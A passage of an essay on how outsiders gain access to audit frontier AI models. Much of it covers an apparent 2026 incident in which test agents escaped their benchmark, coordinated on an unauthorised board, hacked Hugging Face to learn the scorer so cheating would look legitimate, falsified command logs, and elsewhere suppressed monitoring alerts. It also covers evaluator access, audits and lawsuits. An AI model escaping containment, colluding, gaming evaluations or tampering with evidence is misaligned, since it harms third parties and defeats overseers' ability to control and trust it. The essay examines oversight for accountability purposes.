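*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for queries because auditors can easily repeat them, the answers show how the system actually behaves, and queries carry fewer risks than deeper access. But the paper treats them as the minimum for an informative audit, so it doesn't really contradict Casper and colleagues.

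Developers object to deeper access because of security, secrecy and the resources an audit takes. The security objection is serious, because nobody can take back stolen parameters and every extra copy gives thieves another target. But an auditor doesn't need a copy. The developer can run the auditor's code on its own computers, or let the auditor work in a guarded room. Secrecy is harder to protect, because an expert who learns how a company trains its models keeps that knowledge and may later work for a rival. Audits also take computing power and the time of staff who have other work.

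### Who had which access in 2026

Government testers in the UK and the US have some of the deepest access to models, but developers give it voluntarily. In May the US center, CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

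*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has similar access but no legal power to demand it. It credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. In September, this access turned out to depend on the US government as well as the developers. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House reportedly asked the two companies not to share their newest models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The companies released those models to the public on 22 September. A British tester could have bought access to the guarded versions then, like anyone else, but would have missed the chance to report problems before release.

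The US dropped the request in October, according to a newspaper report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra a month later, but nothing prevents a similar request in future.

The American center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has problems of its own. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that three senior officials would move there. Being closer to the president could bring the center money and influence,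 as some think, but it could also lead to politicians altering or suppressing its findings, as critics fear.

The test standards are also partly secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking ability of advanced models. It had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). If a developer had announced that its model passed, outsiders could not have known what passing meant.

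Private evaluators such as Irregular and METR negotiate terms with each developer. Those who don't have the access an employee would have sometimes ask the developer to provide the missing information in writing. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Written answers give weaker assurance than seeing the evidence, but a company takes a risk if it gives a false one.

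Academics mostly have the same access as paying customers, unless a developer gives them more. They can examine the parameters of open-weight models, which lag some months behind closed ones. A method for detecting hidden abilities in an open model may also work on a closed one, but a measurement of how dangerous the open model is won't apply to the closed one.

The EU relies less on developers' voluntary cooperation. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and, if those aren't enough, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. These powers are aimed at models on the European market, so they might not cover a research model that a company never releases, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. China requires companies to pass a security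 assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, though its rules mostly concern content. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like AISI, including France and Japan. If the US can ask developers to keep models from AISI, these bodies can hardly rely on getting early access either.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible,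 and said so publicly a day later.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark had contributed.

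OpenAI planned to host the investigators on site for two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total. With the extra time, they went from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion, to about 1,300, and substantially revised their account.

| What the investigators had | What they didn't have |
|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning | Any way to query the main model |
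| About 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's own report before publication |
| Free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data | A free choice of questions and dates |

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of those ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the task demands, and agents with impossible tasks tended to look for ways to cheat.

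The investigation also corrected the public explanation of the attack, which reporters in July had described as an attempt to steal the answers to the benchmark. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. In their written reasoning, they most often said they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could make cheating look legitimate. This changes the remedy for developers, since securing the answers wouldn't have removed that motive.

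The agents had tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified records of commands. The investigators found only small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer.

Since OpenAI had supplied all the data, the investigators needed to check whether any was missing. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. Hiding an agent from this check would have meant removing its messages as well as its transcript, and other agents' replies might still have revealed it. The check can't detect communication outside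 the board, though the investigators think there was little of it.

The investigators couldn't have read all the transcripts in six days. If these averaged a million tokens each, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time reading. So the investigators used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the analysis. Sol made errors that they were slow to catch, and its analysis often took the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. They saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. A second analysis with another company's model would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed the transcripts to leave its systems.

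OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators stated at the top that they had noted every removal important to their conclusions. One concerned how the company had trained and used the main model. Readers who trust the investigators therefore know roughly where the gaps are. METR and Redwood took no payment apart from free use of Sol. They depend on OpenAI for future invitations, which could make any evaluator reluctant to criticise, though nothing suggests that it did so here.

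The limits on the investigation's scope matter more than the redactions. The investigators could not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in went, or whether the planned fixes would prevent another one. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. The report therefore provides good evidence of what the agents did that week but very little evidence of whether OpenAI could stop them from doing it again, which a hospital with records to protect would want to know.

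Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI for information about the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that the company engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings. Hugging Face's own account, published on 29 July, is a more independent source. Forlini found it more technical than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. As the victim, Hugging Face could only record what reached its systems, but OpenAI doesn't control those records.

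The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to OpenAI's "extremely restrictive terms" and asked for access like the NTSB's. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has a legal right to inspect wreckage and records, and it publishes its conclusions without the airline's approval. METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. That would make investigations more regular, but the company would still decide what to show investigators.

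### Evidence that a court can demand

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state had already investigated and now calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public and developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

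The court may reject these allegations, but the suit could bring out evidence either way. Bonta says the true extent of the violations is unknown because OpenAI hasn't been transparent. If the case goes ahead, each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath, and a judge can punish a refusal. The state could therefore ask about matters that OpenAI kept out of the outside investigation, such as who saw the early warning signs and what they did about them.

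State officials can also demand evidence without suing first. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information. The answers go to the attorney general, who may or may not publish them.

Lawsuits are a slow way to learn about AI models. A case can take years, and OpenAI will have replaced the models several times by then. Courts often keep trade secrets sealed, and a settlement could end the case before outsiders see the documents.

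Lawsuits may also make companies less open. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosures, including one in October that some of its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts. Company lawyers will notice that publishing this helped the other side. Aviation has a partial remedy, since US law bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages. A similar rule for AI incidents would need legislation, and it would have to let states act against companies that had been reckless.

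### Working without access

Outside experts can check some claims without the developer's cooperation. Public vulnerability records are the most developed source for this. Mosk used them to study the effects of early access to Mythos Preview without using the model himself.

Outsiders can also try to repeat a claimed result with a public model. Suppose a developer reports that its restricted model finds a flaw in 8 of 10 runs. If a public model finds the same flaw in 7 of 10, the claim is believable, but the restricted model's ability is less unusual than it sounded. If the public model never finds it, outsiders learn little, because the restricted model may be better. The public model also has to search the whole program, which AISLE's FreeBSD test did not require.

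Outsiders can also check a finding once the developer publishes proof of it, as Anthropic does when the secrecy period behind its cryptographic commitments ends. Anyone with the skill can run the proof on the old version of the program, where it should trigger the flaw, and on the repaired version, where it shouldn't. This test shows that the flaw existed and that the fix stops that particular trigger, but not whether the model found the flaw without human help or how many false alarms came with it.

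Secure facilities are a compromise between secrecy and access. Statistical offices have long let researchers analyse confidential records in guarded rooms, where staff check the results before they leave, but only to make sure they don't identify anyone. The same arrangement could work for a model's parameters and internal logs. However, an AI developer checking the results would have an interest in what they show, so somebody else should decide what counts as a secret.

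Researchers whom a developer hasn't invited to test its models need legal protection more than they need a room to work in. Someone who tests a model's refusals by sending it 100 forbidden requests looks just like an attacker, and a developer that closes accounts after a few such requests will stop both. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but a company can still close a researcher's account or sue. The protection that Longpre and colleagues propose would help with both and would cost much less than giving every researcher special access, though it wouldn't cover models that aren't on sale.

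### What an expert panel can conclude

The National Academies consultation shows what experts can learn when they rely mainly on published research and their own knowledge. It used these sources and was paid for by a family charitable fund, which makes it more independent of developers than an evaluation on a developer's premises.

The experts could judge the direction of change. They expected AI to favour attackers at first, and concluded that controlling access to advanced models may delay the spread of their abilities but is unlikely to work for long, because those abilities also spread through open models and other routes. They compared the present with the late 1990s, when organisations connected computers to the internet much faster than they secured them. Security improved only after major incidents had led to reporting rules, better software practices and cyber insurance. The comparison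 is a reason to expect a dangerous period, but it can't show how long it will last.

They also found that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI systems attack or defend, or to track how those abilities change. This is probably their most useful conclusion for anyone who relies on test results, because when two evaluators reach different verdicts on the same model, as AISI and Irregular seemed to do with Astra, there is no agreed standard for judging which is closer to the truth.

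But a panel like this can't determine whether a particular model's safeguards work, or whether a developer missed an incident last month. Its terms also ruled out formal findings and recommendations. Its conclusions are best read as informed expert opinion. They are likely to stay relevant longer than a test score because they don't depend on any one model.

### Whether a few trusted bodies are enough

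Some examination has to be limited to a few people. A version of Astra without safeguards would be dangerous to give to thousands of researchers, and a flaw in the safeguards needs to stay private until the developer has fixed it. A small body can also develop skills and secure facilities that a university department can't afford. On this argument, the public doesn't need to see the evidence as long as someone competent and honest has.

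The public then has to take the examiners on trust as well as the developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" rather than verifiable evidence. The events of 2026 support that objection. One government could interrupt another's access with a request, and the American center stopped reporting publicly when the public had most reason to want its results.

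A small group of examiners is also more likely to miss mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of spotting a given mistake in a test. The chance that at least one of them spots it is about 78% for three reviewers working independently and over 99% for ten. If the three all use the same data and methods, their combined chance may be hardly better than 40%. Money is also a limit, since at $400,000 each for model use alone, 25 investigations like the one at OpenAI would use up CAISSI's entire annual budget.

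Experts who examine models openly make plenty of mistakes, but other people can correct them, which is impossible when an evaluation stays secret. For example, KIberblick could question VulnCheck's count of fixes because both could read Anthropic's public record.

Trusted bodies can't replace open scrutiny, but they can make it much better informed. AISI disclosed the weaknesses of Zero Energy, so readers without access to the unguarded model could still debate what Astra's success meant. More bodies could likewise publish their methods, results and terms of access, withholding only details that would help an attacker. AISI is working with industry on shared practices, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes clear that it isn't seeking to make them mandatory. It would help if voluntary agreements guaranteed evaluators the right to publish and had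 someone other than the developer settle disputes over redactions. Without that right, even an evaluator with excellent access may be unable to help a hospital, for example, judge the model.
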